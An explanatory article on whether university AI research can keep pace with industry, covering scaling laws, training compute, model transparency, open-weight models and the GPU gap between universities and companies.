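# Whether academic AI research can keep pace with companies that hold more data and computing power

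## How AI research came to depend on large datasets and computers

University researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) mostly publish their findings in enough detail for others to check. Companies build models to sell, and disclose as much about them as suits their business. Until the early 2000s the two did roughly equal amounts of research, according to Eastwood in *Study: Industry now dominates AI research*, an article from the MIT Sloan School of Management. Companies have since pulled ahead. The usual explanation is that deep learning, the method behind nearly all recent progress, works better with more data and computing power. Whether open academic research can keep pace therefore depends on what data and computing power contribute, and on how much of each an improvement requires.

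### What training does

A deep learning model is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets these parameters, which start at random values. For a language model, the training program feeds in a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. The program then computes a number called the loss, which is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability, and adjusts the parameters slightly to lower it. It repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. An image classifier learns in much the same way, but it predicts a label that someone has attached to each picture instead of the next token.

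Training a model takes data, which supplies the examples, and compute, the amount of calculation needed to learn from them. Researchers count compute in FLOP, single arithmetic operations, and most of them train on GPUs, chips that perform many simple calculations at once. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that training a language model takes about six operations per parameter per token: two to produce the prediction and about four to work out the adjustments to the parameters. Total compute is therefore C ≈ 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens needs about 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

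In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models to find out how to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and training text. They concluded that the two should increase in equal proportion. They tested this with Chinchilla, a language model from Google's laboratory DeepMind that used the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, but had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the training text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. A small model can learn only so much from more text, and a huge model with too little text stays undertrained, so a laboratory that can increase only one of the two gains little.

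Training now usually happens in stages. The first stage, pretraining, takes the most compute, and in it the model learns general patterns from a very large and varied dataset. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose, such as answering medical questions, and often changes only some of the parameters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) reports that pretraining a large commercial model may take months, while fine-tuning it typically takes minutes to hours. A university group can therefore do a lot with a model that someone else has pretrained, if it is given access to the model.

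### ImageNet, AlexNet and the move into companies

AI research's dependence on large datasets and computers began with ImageNet, a dataset built at a university. Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009), then at Princeton, took its categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy, and queried image search engines for each one in several languages. Only about one search result in ten showed the right thing, so they paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to vote on every picture, and asked for more votes where the category was harder to judge. In a sample of 80 categories, 99.7% of the pictures they kept were correct. The first release held 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories, and anyone could download it.

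From 2010, an annual contest used part of ImageNet, with about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. Every team trained on the same images, and the organisers scored every entry on the same test set. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) record in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* that more than fifty institutions took part. The main score was the top-5 error, the share of test images for which the model's five best guesses did not include the right label.

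Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, researchers at the University of Toronto, won the 2012 ImageNet competition with a neural network now known as AlexNet. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports a top-5 error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, though a recent textbook, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), gives 16.4% for AlexNet. The network had 60 million parameters and trained for five to six days on two GPUs with 3 gigabytes of memory each. The researchers wrote that its size was limited mainly by the GPUs' memory and by how long they were willing to train it. They expected better results simply from faster GPUs and bigger datasets.

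The computing power used to train milestone AI models has grown much faster since about 2010. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimates the training compute of more than a hundred such models. Before 2010 it doubled about every 20 months, or 64-fold in ten years. Afterwards it doubled about every six months, which would be a millionfold increase in ten years if the pace held. In late 2015, beginning with DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, large corporations also started training models with 10 to 100 times the compute of other models at the time. Sevilla and colleagues are not confident that these larger models form a separate class.

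Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, treat the 2012 contest as the turning point. In their account, researchers everywhere had used much the same general-purpose processors and competed on the quality of their ideas, until specialised hardware gave an advantage to whoever could afford it. Large training runs also need dedicated engineers, because they spread one model over many chips, some of which fail along the way. Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, point out that a group made up of a professor and a few doctoral students does not have such engineers. The work is hard to divide between universities and companies, too. Neil Thompson of MIT, whom Eastwood interviewed, contrasts AI with pharmaceuticals, where universities can look for drug targets and leave the clinical trials to companies. In AI, a new version of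 a large model has to build on the whole of the old one.

In 2017 the standard training set for vision research was still ImageNet's million or so labelled pictures, although GPUs and models had grown every year since AlexNet. In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) gave the cost of labelling as one reason public datasets had not grown. Asking one question for each of 1,000 categories on each of a million images, at a cent a question, would cost $10 million. ImageNet's shortcuts cut this to around $100,000, but a set a hundred times larger would still cost $10 million. Sun and colleagues, most of them at Google, could avoid this cost because the company already had 300 million automatically labelled images.

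### The scaling law

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, measured how much more data helps. Working at the Chinese company Baidu, they took leading models for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, and trained versions of each on larger and larger slices of the same dataset, roughly doubling the slice each time. The experiments used about 50 years of GPU time. In all four fields the error fell along a curve of the same form:

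error = a × X^(−b)

Here X is the amount of training data, and a and b are constants that the researchers fit to their measurements. Later work found the same form with compute as X. Researchers call such a formula a scaling law, and the exponent b sets the price of progress. Suppose a laboratory wants to halve the error and must multiply X by some factor k to do it. Then a × (kX)^(−b) has to equal half of a × X^(−b), so k^(−b) = 1/2, and

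k = 2^(1/b)

When a model's error falls as a power of the amount of training data, the exponent determines how much more data is needed to halve the error. With an exponent of 0.3, halving the error takes about 10 times as much data, and with an exponent of 0.1 it takes 1,024 times as much. Older theory had led people to expect an exponent of 0.5 or 1, which would require only four times or twice as much. Hestness and colleagues measured exponents between 0.07 and 0.35, and at 0.07 each halving takes about 20,000 times as much data.

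They also found that better model designs lowered a but did not change b. When b is small, a modest improvement in design has the same effect as a lot more data. A design that cuts a by a fifth is equivalent to having about twice the data if b is 0.3, and about nine times the data if b is 0.1. Universities can therefore partly make up for having less data by designing better models, but a company can apply a published design to its larger dataset and keep its lead.

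The "error" in the formula is only the part that more training can remove. Nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty, so some loss remains however good the model is. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) separates this floor, the irreducible loss, from the reducible loss above it, and it is the reducible loss that follows the scaling law. For language models Hoffmann and colleagues fitted

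loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (2022), the paper that introduced Chinchilla, estimates a language model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, as the sum of three terms. One is fixed at 1.69, one shrinks as the model gains parameters, and one shrinks as it trains on more tokens. For Chinchilla, the last two are about 0.08 and 0.16, for a total near 1.94. Halving both would take about 8 times the parameters and 12 times the tokens. Because training compute is proportional to the product of parameters and tokens, it would rise about 90-fold, while the total loss would fall only to about 1.81.

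Small differences in loss can go with large differences in ability. The scaling law puts Gopher's loss only about 0.06 above Chinchilla's, yet Chinchilla's average accuracy on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, was more than 7% better. The law does not predict how much useful skill a model gains from a given fall in loss.

Kaplan and colleagues reported much smaller exponents than Hoffmann's, about 0.095 for data and 0.05 for compute, but they fitted the whole loss without subtracting a floor, so the two sets of exponents describe different quantities. A scaling law is also a fit to measurements over a limited range. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against treating it as a universal theorem, since different experiments give different slopes.

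### What open research promises

In open, peer-reviewed research, scientists write up their methods and send the paper to a journal or, more often in computer science, a conference. The editors pass it to referees, independent researchers who judge whether the evidence supports the claims and can ask for changes or recommend rejection. The paper should contain enough detail for another group to repeat the work and get the same result. Referees seldom rerun the experiments, so much of the checking happens after publication, when other groups try to repeat the work.

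AlexNet met this standard well. Krizhevsky and colleagues described the network layer by layer, gave the training settings and released their code. The training images were public, and the contest organisers kept the 2012 test labels, so the team could not score its own results. Any group with two similar graphics cards and a week to train the network could try to reproduce the result.

Companies more often describe new models in technical reports, which their own staff write and which they post when they like. No referee has to approve the text, and the company decides what to leave out. These reports can be careful and informative, but van Duijn and colleagues observe that the companies behind commercial models seldom publish every element of the model and its training, because they want to keep a competitive edge. Firms also have reasons to publish, and Besiroglu and colleagues mention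 recruiting, reputation and stopping a rival from patenting the idea. Those reasons encourage firms to disclose enough to impress, which may be less than others need to repeat the work.

Outsiders can check only part of the Chinchilla paper's work. The paper gives the fitted formula, explains the fitting method and breaks the training text down by source and size. But the text is MassiveText, a private DeepMind collection, so outsiders cannot inspect it or repeat the main experiment, however many GPUs they have. Hoffmann and colleagues also ran part of the analysis on C4, a public collection of web pages, and again found that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. Outsiders can check that result, which may be the part that matters for a general law.

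Model releases vary in openness. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run or fine-tune it, but its training data and code may stay secret. A fully open model includes its data and code, so others can repeat the training. Academics can study either kind. Google released its language model BERT in 2018, and Besiroglu and colleagues found that the number of papers on BERT and its relatives at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. This university research is open and peer-reviewed, but a company determined its subject by deciding what to release.

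### The argument for public data

These facts feed an argument about policy, which runs in four steps:

1. Better models need more data and more compute.
2. Companies have more of both than universities do.
3. Methods for small datasets cannot make up the difference.
4. Therefore large datasets should be made public.

The first three steps are factual claims, and each could be true in one field and false in another. The fourth is a proposal, and not everyone who accepts the first three supports it. Ahmed and Wahed favour a national research cloud, which would give universities access to computers. Sun and colleagues wanted the vision community to build larger datasets together, without requiring any company to give up its own.

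The proposal also assumes, though the four steps leave this out, that data is what universities lack most. This is doubtful for general text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimate that the best model trained with 10^21 FLOP, about a six-hundredth of Chinchilla's budget, has about 2.9 billion parameters. Such a model would train on about 58 billion tokens. C4 alone holds roughly 180 billion, judging by the share of it used to train Chinchilla. A laboratory with that computing budget already has about three times as much public web text as it can use. It would gain from a larger computer, or from kinds of data that the public web does not contain.

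## What keeping pace means, and what the record shows

How much a university loses by having less data and compute than a company depends on what it is trying to do. Keeping pace can mean building frontier models, the most capable models in existence at a given time. It can also mean inventing methods that the rest of the field adopts, checking what companies claim about their models, or using models close to the current best for research in any science.

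Universities can contribute methods to leading AI models while building few large models themselves. In 2022 a group based mainly at Stanford University published FlashAttention, a faster way to carry out attention, the calculation by which a language model relates each token to the others. It gives exactly the same answer as the older procedure but spends less time moving data in and out of the GPU's memory. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists it among 36 methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, leading open-weight models of 2024 from Meta and DeepSeek. Yet according to Besiroglu and colleagues, universities working without a company made one of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022.

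### Building frontier models

The research institute Epoch AI keeps a list of "notable" models, chosen because they advanced the state of the art, have historical importance or drew many citations. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, uses this list and includes 95 notable models for 2025. Companies made 87 of them, companies and universities together made five, other organisations made two, and universities on their own made one. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba released 42 between them. Epoch AI found no notable model from universities alone for 2024, according to the essay *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026).

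Epoch AI's staff choose the models by hand and keep adding older ones, so the total for a given year changes from one edition to the next. Stanford HAI cautions that the list is not a census. The criteria probably put universities at a disadvantage. A good translation model for a language with few speakers is unlikely to draw as many citations as a general chatbot, and a paper from late 2025 had had little time to gather any when Stanford HAI copied the list in February 2026. Correcting for these problems might raise the number of university models from one to several, but it would take dozens to change the overall comparison.

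Besiroglu and colleagues studied the quarter of 650 notable models that used the most compute for their time. Academic laboratories made about 65% of these in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. By 2022, teams made up only of company researchers made about 81%. The largest model that an academic team had trained without labelled data was ProtT5-XXL, a model of protein sequences. Even with access to supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the team used less than 1% of the compute used to train the largest company model.

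Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson reported a similar trend in *Science* in 2023. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI* summarises their figures. Companies made 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. On 20 standard tests of abilities such as image recognition and translation, companies had the leading model 26% of the time in 2013 and 90% of the time in 2022. The test figures count models built jointly with universities as company models, so they overstate what companies did alone, but the same rule applies to both years.

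Besides lacking compute, universities lost many of the people who could have run large projects, as companies hired nearly 70% of new AI PhDs in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Besiroglu and colleagues found that Chinese research organisations made a notable fraction of the large models built outside industry. They point to government-sponsored laboratories such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which give researchers unusually generous funding and compute. Public institutions can train large models when a government pays, but even these laboratories produce few frontier models.

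### Inventing methods

New methods have often needed far less compute than the models that later used them. For each of the 36 methods, Barnett went back to the paper that introduced it and added up the operations used to train every model in its experiments. He also worked out the speed of the hardware from the number and type of GPUs. He gives speed in TFLOP/s, or trillions of operations per second. By his figures one H100, a GPU that Nvidia introduced in 2022, manages about 1,000 TFLOP/s. These are six of his examples, with the places where the inventors worked:

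| Method | What it does | Where the inventors worked | Operations (FLOP) | Hardware speed (TFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2016) | Splits text into tokens | University of Edinburgh | 9 × 10^18 | 23 |
| Transformer (2017) | Basic design of most language models | Mainly Google | 4 × 10^19 | 85 |
| AdamW (2018) | Sets the size of each adjustment in training | University of Freiburg | 1.8 × 10^19 | No estimate |
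| RMSNorm (2019) | Keeps numbers inside the network in a workable range | Universities of Edinburgh and Zurich | 1.4 × 10^20 | 149 |
| ZeRO (2020) | Spreads the training of one model over many GPUs | Microsoft | Negligible | 50,000 |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Speeds up attention | Mainly Stanford University | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2,540 |

A single H100 is faster than all the hardware used for byte-pair encoding, the Transformer or RMSNorm. At full speed, it would complete the Transformer paper's experiments in about 11 hours. ZeRO needed the equivalent of 50 H100s, because testing a method for spreading a model over many GPUs requires many GPUs. Universities account for four of the six methods, but Barnett chose these as illustrations, so the universities' share of all 36 may be different.

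Barnett asked whether governments could slow AI progress by limiting the compute that researchers may use. The answer also applies to universities, whose budgets impose a similar limit. A cap of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the 36 methods, as would a cap on total operations at the level needed to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model.

These figures understate the compute needed to invent a method. Published papers leave out most failed experiments, and a method often needs a much larger test, reported later in someone else's paper, before anyone trusts it in a big model. Barnett had to leave out the methods that companies keep secret, which may have needed more compute. Developers also tend to cite their own work. DeepSeek invented five of the 17 methods he found in DeepSeek-V3.

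Compute requirements are also rising. Among new methods whose experiments used a meaningful amount of compute, the number of operations grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. The speed of the hardware they ran on grew by a factor of about 2.1 a year, but the speed a dollar buys grew by only about 1.3. A laboratory with a flat budget therefore falls behind the typical inventor by a factor of about 1.6 every year, or about 12 in five years. If the trend holds, the median new method in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s. Barnett adds that researchers short of compute would probably run smaller experiments and drop unpromising ones sooner, so the trend may overstate how much compute they need.

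Most published research still comes from universities. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) searched the titles and abstracts of 34,828 papers accepted at eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024. They found 5,889 on foundation models, the large pretrained models that people adapt to many tasks. The median accepted paper used four GPUs, but a few used so many that the mean was 46. When they added about 600 rejected or withdrawn submissions, 4,851 papers had a senior author at a university and 1,425 had one at a company. They classified papers written jointly by university and company researchers by the senior author's affiliation. Google and Microsoft each published more than any single university.

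The GPU figures are based on limited data, since only about one paper in six gave the number of GPUs. Hao and colleagues used a language model to extract the figures from the papers, and surveyed 229 first authors about 312 papers as a check. For 140 papers, they could compare the published number with the one the author gave them. The author had used more GPUs than the paper reported in 46% of these cases and fewer in 15%. Some authors explained that they had left out experiments, or had described only the set-up that ran most of them. The true median may therefore be above four.

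Hao and colleagues found that papers that used more compute tend to get more citations, and that the link is stronger for total computing speed than for the number of GPUs. They also connect GPU access to a better chance of acceptance, but the evidence is weak. Only one of the eight conferences in the study, ICLR, publishes its rejected papers, and its accepted and rejected papers used very similar amounts of compute.

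Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, compared computing power with citations for 13,921 papers from three conferences on language processing. They measured computing power as the number of GPUs in each paper's largest set-up multiplied by the speed of that type of GPU. For papers from 2020 to 2023, the fifth with the most computing power held 84–90% of the total but received only 27–32% of the citations. With year, conference and topic held constant, ten times the computing power was associated with a rise of 3.5 percentage points in a paper's citation rank. Adding computing power to the model explained only about 0.4% more of the variation in that rank. The measure leaves out how long each project used the hardware, and fewer than half of the papers gave enough detail to be included. Despite these limits, the result makes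 it unlikely that computing power is the main factor in which papers other researchers cite.

Neither study covers methods that companies never publish. If companies published less while universities published as much as before, universities' share of papers would rise even though they had not caught up at all. Academics also choose subjects that suit their hardware. Only 13% of the papers that Hao and colleagues classified were mainly about pretraining, the one stage where papers used significantly more GPUs. Besiroglu and colleagues found that, among the 25 largest areas of machine learning, the share of papers written only by academics fell fastest between 2012 and 2021 in areas where papers came to mention compute more often.

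Researchers disagree about whether one GPU is enough for good work. The Conference on Language Modeling asks its referees to remember that most researchers lack access to large-scale compute. It acknowledges in its guidelines that some small-scale results will fail at larger scale, but asks the programme committee to "make a bet on them". *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* also credits academics with ideas that began under tight limits and later scaled up. However, Chen and colleagues found that the share of papers using one or two GPUs fell from 49.5% in 2020 to 35.9% in 2025.

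How much computing power it takes to test a new method depends on the kind of method. FlashAttention computes the same result as the procedure it replaces, so a small test is enough to show that it is correct, and a larger one only has to measure how much time it saves. But a change to the way a model learns may help a small model and do nothing for a large one. One GPU may be enough to discover such a change, but finding out whether it helps frontier models takes many more, so a company usually runs that test.

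University papers also tend to be more novel than company papers, but are less often highly cited. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) sorts papers from AI conferences between 1995 and 2020 by whether their authors worked at universities, companies or both. Papers from 2015 by company teams were about 74% more likely than those by university teams to be in the most-cited tenth. In 2020, the median novelty score of university teams was 2.8 times that of company teams. Both differences remained after adjusting for subfield, team size, year, and the authors' seniority and past citations, though the citation gap shrank by about 30%.

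"Novelty" here means that a paper cites an unusual combination of earlier work. One high-scoring paper combined Bayesian statistics, neural networks and chest X-rays. A paper can score high without being useful to anyone. The data also end in 2020, before large language models came to dominate much of the field.

Joint work by companies and universities does not seem to combine the high citation counts of company papers with the novelty of academic ones. Papers from teams led by company researchers had many citations and low novelty, like those of companies, while papers from teams led by academics showed the opposite pattern. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025), a study of papers with public code, found that mixed teams took up questions and working habits close to those of companies, and that their papers and code both did better than those of university-only teams.

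Liang and colleagues conclude that the field needs both kinds of research. Brookings adds that universities and companies cannot easily divide the work because basic and applied research overlap in AI. For example, Google researchers invented the Transformer, and companies put it to use almost at once. The table above supports part of each view. Universities invented methods that the leading models depend on, so in this sense they have kept up at least until recently, but there is no area in which only universities invent methods.

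### Checking what companies claim

How thoroughly outsiders can check a company's claims about a model depends on what the company makes available. If it offers an API, an interface that lets other people's programs send the model questions and receive answers, anyone can run a standard test on the model and compare the score with the advertised one. Checking whether the test questions were in the training data requires access to that data.

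Researchers can still achieve a lot by testing AI systems from the outside. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini, an academic, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, showed that commercial face-recognition systems were biased by gender and race. They needed access to the products but not a large computer. Academics can keep pace at this kind of work as long as companies give them access. Computer-verified proofs written by AI systems are even easier to check, because anyone can run them without knowing how the system was trained.

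Deeper checks are getting harder. Stanford HAI found that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and only four with fully open-source code. In 2020 the two groups were about the same size. Developers released 45 of the 95 models through an API, the most common method that year. For several of their largest models, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of parameters, the size of the training dataset or the length of the training run. Without these figures, outsiders cannot use the scaling laws to tell how much of a new model's improvement came from a better method and how much from more compute.

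The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their models and how they use them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025) reports that the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their training compute, and what happens to their models after release. Stanford CRFM's page for the index, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, gives the 2025 average as 41 and explains that the team raised the standard for several questions, which accounts for part of the fall. The team also scored four companies for the first time, including DeepSeek and xAI.

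The differences between companies are more informative than the change in the average. IBM scored 95 on the new questions, so a company can disclose nearly everything the index covers and stay in business. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) reports that seven of the 13 companies submitted reports on their own models. The index's researchers wrote the reports for the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company cares about it, because the industry as a whole gives companies little reason to disclose or withhold information.

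Peer review can lead a company to disclose more about its models. *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model R1 in September 2025, after eight referees had examined it. At the referees' request, DeepSeek described the kinds of training data it had used and added an account of its safety tests. To address their concern that the model had already seen the test questions, it reported results on tests that appeared only after the model's release. DeepSeek also responded to the suspicion that R1 had learned by copying the outputs of OpenAI's models. Its researchers denied doing this on purpose, but acknowledged that the web text used in pretraining would have contained some AI-written material.

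The paper therefore gives readers better evidence for judging R1 than the company's first report did, and they can also run the model because its weights are public. They still cannot repeat the whole training, because DeepSeek has not released the pretraining data. Referees can ask a company to release more, but the journal decides what to require. In 2024 *Nature* published the paper on AlphaFold 3, the protein-structure model from Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, without the model's code.

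Some companies have also become slower to publish their methods. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back papers on generative AI for six months if it considered them strategically important. Such a delay hurts academics more in AI than in most sciences, since a method can be out of date within a year. Brookings recommends giving academics and other independent experts the access and resources to audit the most important company systems. Besiroglu and colleagues make a similar proposal, and would reserve some public computers for research on the safety and inner workings of large models.

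### Using current models

Scientists in most fields have no reason to build a foundation model, but many could use one. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured how many do. The study covers 1,629 foundation models released by 2024 and 522,248 papers that cite them. A language model sorted the papers, based on the sentences around each citation, into those that mentioned a model in passing, those that used it unchanged, and those that adapted it, for example by fine-tuning. Counting citations alone would have overstated real use by 160%. The share of all scientific papers that used or adapted a foundation model rose from 0.06% in 2016 to 1.5% in 2024. It reached 38% in linguistics and 19% in computer science.

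The models scientists use have grown more slowly than the models developers build. In 2015 the average model in scientific use was 5.4 times as large as the average new one, largely because scientists relied on AlexNet and other image classifiers that were big for their time. By 2024 the average new model was 6.9 times as large as the average model in use. Nearly three-quarters of the models scientists used in 2024 had fewer than a billion parameters, while about three-quarters of the new ones had more. Scientists' models were also old, averaging 3.3 years at the time of use in linguistics and chemistry papers and 6.0 years in physics papers.

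Whether this holds science back is less certain. Papers that used larger models appeared in more prominent journals, and a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with about 1.2 times as many citations, with field and year held constant. Trišović and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive. A well-funded laboratory can afford larger models but also has other advantages in getting its work published and cited. Many scientists also have no use for a large language model. Vision models made up 62% of the use that Trišović and colleagues counted, and a biologist who wants to pick out cells in microscope images may need only a small model from 2019.

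The study mainly covers open-access papers in English, and it misses models that authors used without citing. It also stops in 2024. Between 2020 and 2023, the use of closed models grew by 423% a year, compared with 24% for open ones, and much of the growth in closed models was in very large language models. The gap in size may therefore have narrowed since the study ended.

Scientists who want a better model can get one quickly. From 2019 to 2024, 78% of the models they used were open-weight. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, it found the open-weight model with the highest score on an index that combines many tests, then counted back to the last date when no existing model was clearly better. In April, the open-weight Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored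 151.6, and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4.

The test favors open-weight models because it counts one as having caught up unless the older leader was better by a statistically significant margin. If the open-weight model has to score higher, the lag becomes six months. Epoch AI thinks the true gap may be even wider. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones, and the leading companies sometimes hold back their best models. *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's list of its research on the subject, also includes longer estimates for particular skills from autumn 2026, with lags of six to seven months for cybersecurity and about seven for working out how to assemble IKEA furniture.

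The models scientists use lag by three to six years, but the models available to them lag by only several months, so limited access cannot explain the delay. Some of it must come from the time it takes to finish and publish a paper, and some from the cost and difficulty of running large models. Familiar models are also easier to compare with earlier results. Releasing newer models would do little to solve these problems, although more computers and technical help might.

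The short lag also does not show that universities are keeping up, because the leading open-weight models come from companies, chiefly Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai in China. Z.ai is a partial exception, since Epoch AI credits some of its 2025 models jointly to Tsinghua University. Training these models takes several times 10^24 FLOP, thousands of times the 10^21 FLOP of the small laboratory in the earlier example. Academics benefit from open-weight models but have no say over whether companies keep releasing them. Hao and colleagues found that Meta's open-weight Llama models were the most used in papers on foundation models between 2022 and 2024. But in April 2026 Meta released its new model, Muse Spark, only through an API.

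## How large the hardware gap is and what shared computers change

Academics who do not want to depend on which models companies release can train their own, but their GPUs limit the size of those models. Surveys, purchase announcements and one careful set of timings show what those GPUs can train.

### GPUs at universities, laboratories and companies

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports an April 2024 survey of 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions on how many GPUs they could use for a single experiment. About 60% were PhD students. Most respondents had between one and eight GPUs, usually for days at a time, and the typical respondent had four. Only 10% had access to H100s, then the newest type. Renting from a cloud company made little difference, because 85% had no budget for it. Renting is also expensive for steady use. A machine with eight A100s,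 the generation before the H100, cost less than $200,000 to buy, but reserving one from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000.

Two-thirds of the respondents rated their satisfaction with their university's computers at three out of five or lower. Some waited two or three days for a turn. For 41%, the university's cluster could not run one job across several machines, so a model had to fit on a single machine. Khandelwal and colleagues found their respondents through Twitter, Slack and word of mouth, so the percentages are rough, but Hao and colleagues' median of four GPUs per published paper also suggests that hardware is limited. Conditions vary widely between institutions. A professor at an American liberal arts college had four desktop graphics cards and no cluster, while a researcher in Switzerland expected a share of a new national machine with 10,000 H100s.

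Harvard has one of the largest academic clusters in the United States. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Weighs $25 Million Investment to Double University-Wide AI Computing Capacity* (2026), its Kempner Institute runs 1,144 Nvidia GPUs, including 384 H100s and 424 of the newer H200s. A $500 million gift from Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and Priscilla Chan helped pay for the cluster. Even there, the standard rules limit each user to 16 GPUs at once and each account, which several people may share, to 96. Bernardo Sabatini, who co-directs the institute, calls demand for GPUs at Harvard "essentially infinite". Harvard is considering spending about $25 million, or roughly $22,000 per GPU, on a second cluster of similar size for the whole university.

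Stanford HAI's *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (2024) points out that Meta announced it would buy 350,000 H100 GPUs in the same week that Princeton announced it would buy 300. xAI was then training its Grok model on 100,000 H100s. Stanford HAI estimated that companies had more than 1,000 times as much compute as universities.

Those figures date from late 2024, and the ratio has probably grown since. Shu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions*, compared the computers of more than 50 leading US research institutions with those of national laboratories and companies. They estimate that capacity grows by about 18% a year at universities, 43% at the national laboratories and 78% in industry. If those rates hold, the ratio of company to university capacity would grow by half every year (1.78 / 1.18 ≈ 1.5) and nearly eightfold in five years. Even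 Harvard's planned doubling would match only about 14 months of company growth at 78% a year.

The national laboratories own much larger public machines than any university. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, has about 37,600 GPUs, and academics can apply for time on it. On the standard speed test for supercomputers, it is nearly 60 times as fast as Frontera at the University of Texas, which was the fastest machine on any US campus when Shu and colleagues wrote. The test uses 64-bit numbers, while AI training mostly uses 16-bit or shorter ones, so a machine's score is only a rough guide to how fast it would train a model. AI projects also share Frontier with simulations of the climate, nuclear fusion and new materials.

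### A frontier model on four GPUs

Khandelwal and colleagues also measured what academic hardware can train. One of their test cases was the one-billion-parameter version of Pythia, a family of fully open language models. Its developers had used 64 A100s for three days, or 192 GPU-days. With standard software settings, four A100s would have needed 41 days. Khandelwal and colleagues tried nearly 3,000 combinations of models, GPUs and settings to find faster settings. Some, such as FlashAttention, speed up the calculation with no trade-off. Others save memory, for example by recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them all. That takes extra computation, but it can leave room to process more text at once, which is sometimes faster overall. With the best combination of settings, the four GPUs needed 18 days, or 72 GPU-days.

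The 18-day training time is an estimate, made by timing a few steps on random data and multiplying by the total number of steps, so it leaves out crashes and restarts. It still shows that a well-equipped university group can pretrain a small language model from scratch. But training time rises quickly with model size, and the 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia would take 170 days on the same four GPUs.

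The one-billion-parameter model gives a way to express the distance to a frontier model in years. Its developers trained it on about 300 billion tokens, so by the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D its training took

6 × 10^9 × 3 × 10^11 = 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP

Four A100s complete about 10^20 FLOP a day. The leading companies no longer disclose enough to calculate the compute of their newest models, so this comparison uses two regulatory thresholds. Rules in the European Union have focused on models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and rules in the United States on models above 10^26. A model at the US threshold takes about 56,000 times as much compute as the small Pythia, which four A100s could train in 18 days. The same four GPUs would need about a million days, or 2,700 years, to train a model at the US threshold, and 270 years for one at the EU threshold. They would need roughly a century to train one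 of the leading open-weight models, which used several times 10^24 FLOP.

Khandelwal and colleagues found that four H100s would train the small Pythia in eight days, or 32 GPU-days. The table applies the same arithmetic to larger machines, counting every GPU in them as an H100.

| Machine | GPUs | Time for 10^25 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical academic in the 2024 survey | 4 A100s | 270 years | 2,700 years |
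| Harvard's Kempner cluster, 2026 | 1,144 | 5 months | 4 years |
| Isambard-AI, the UK's largest public AI computer | 5,444 | 1 month | 11 months |
| Switzerland's national machine | 10,000 | 18 days | 6 months |
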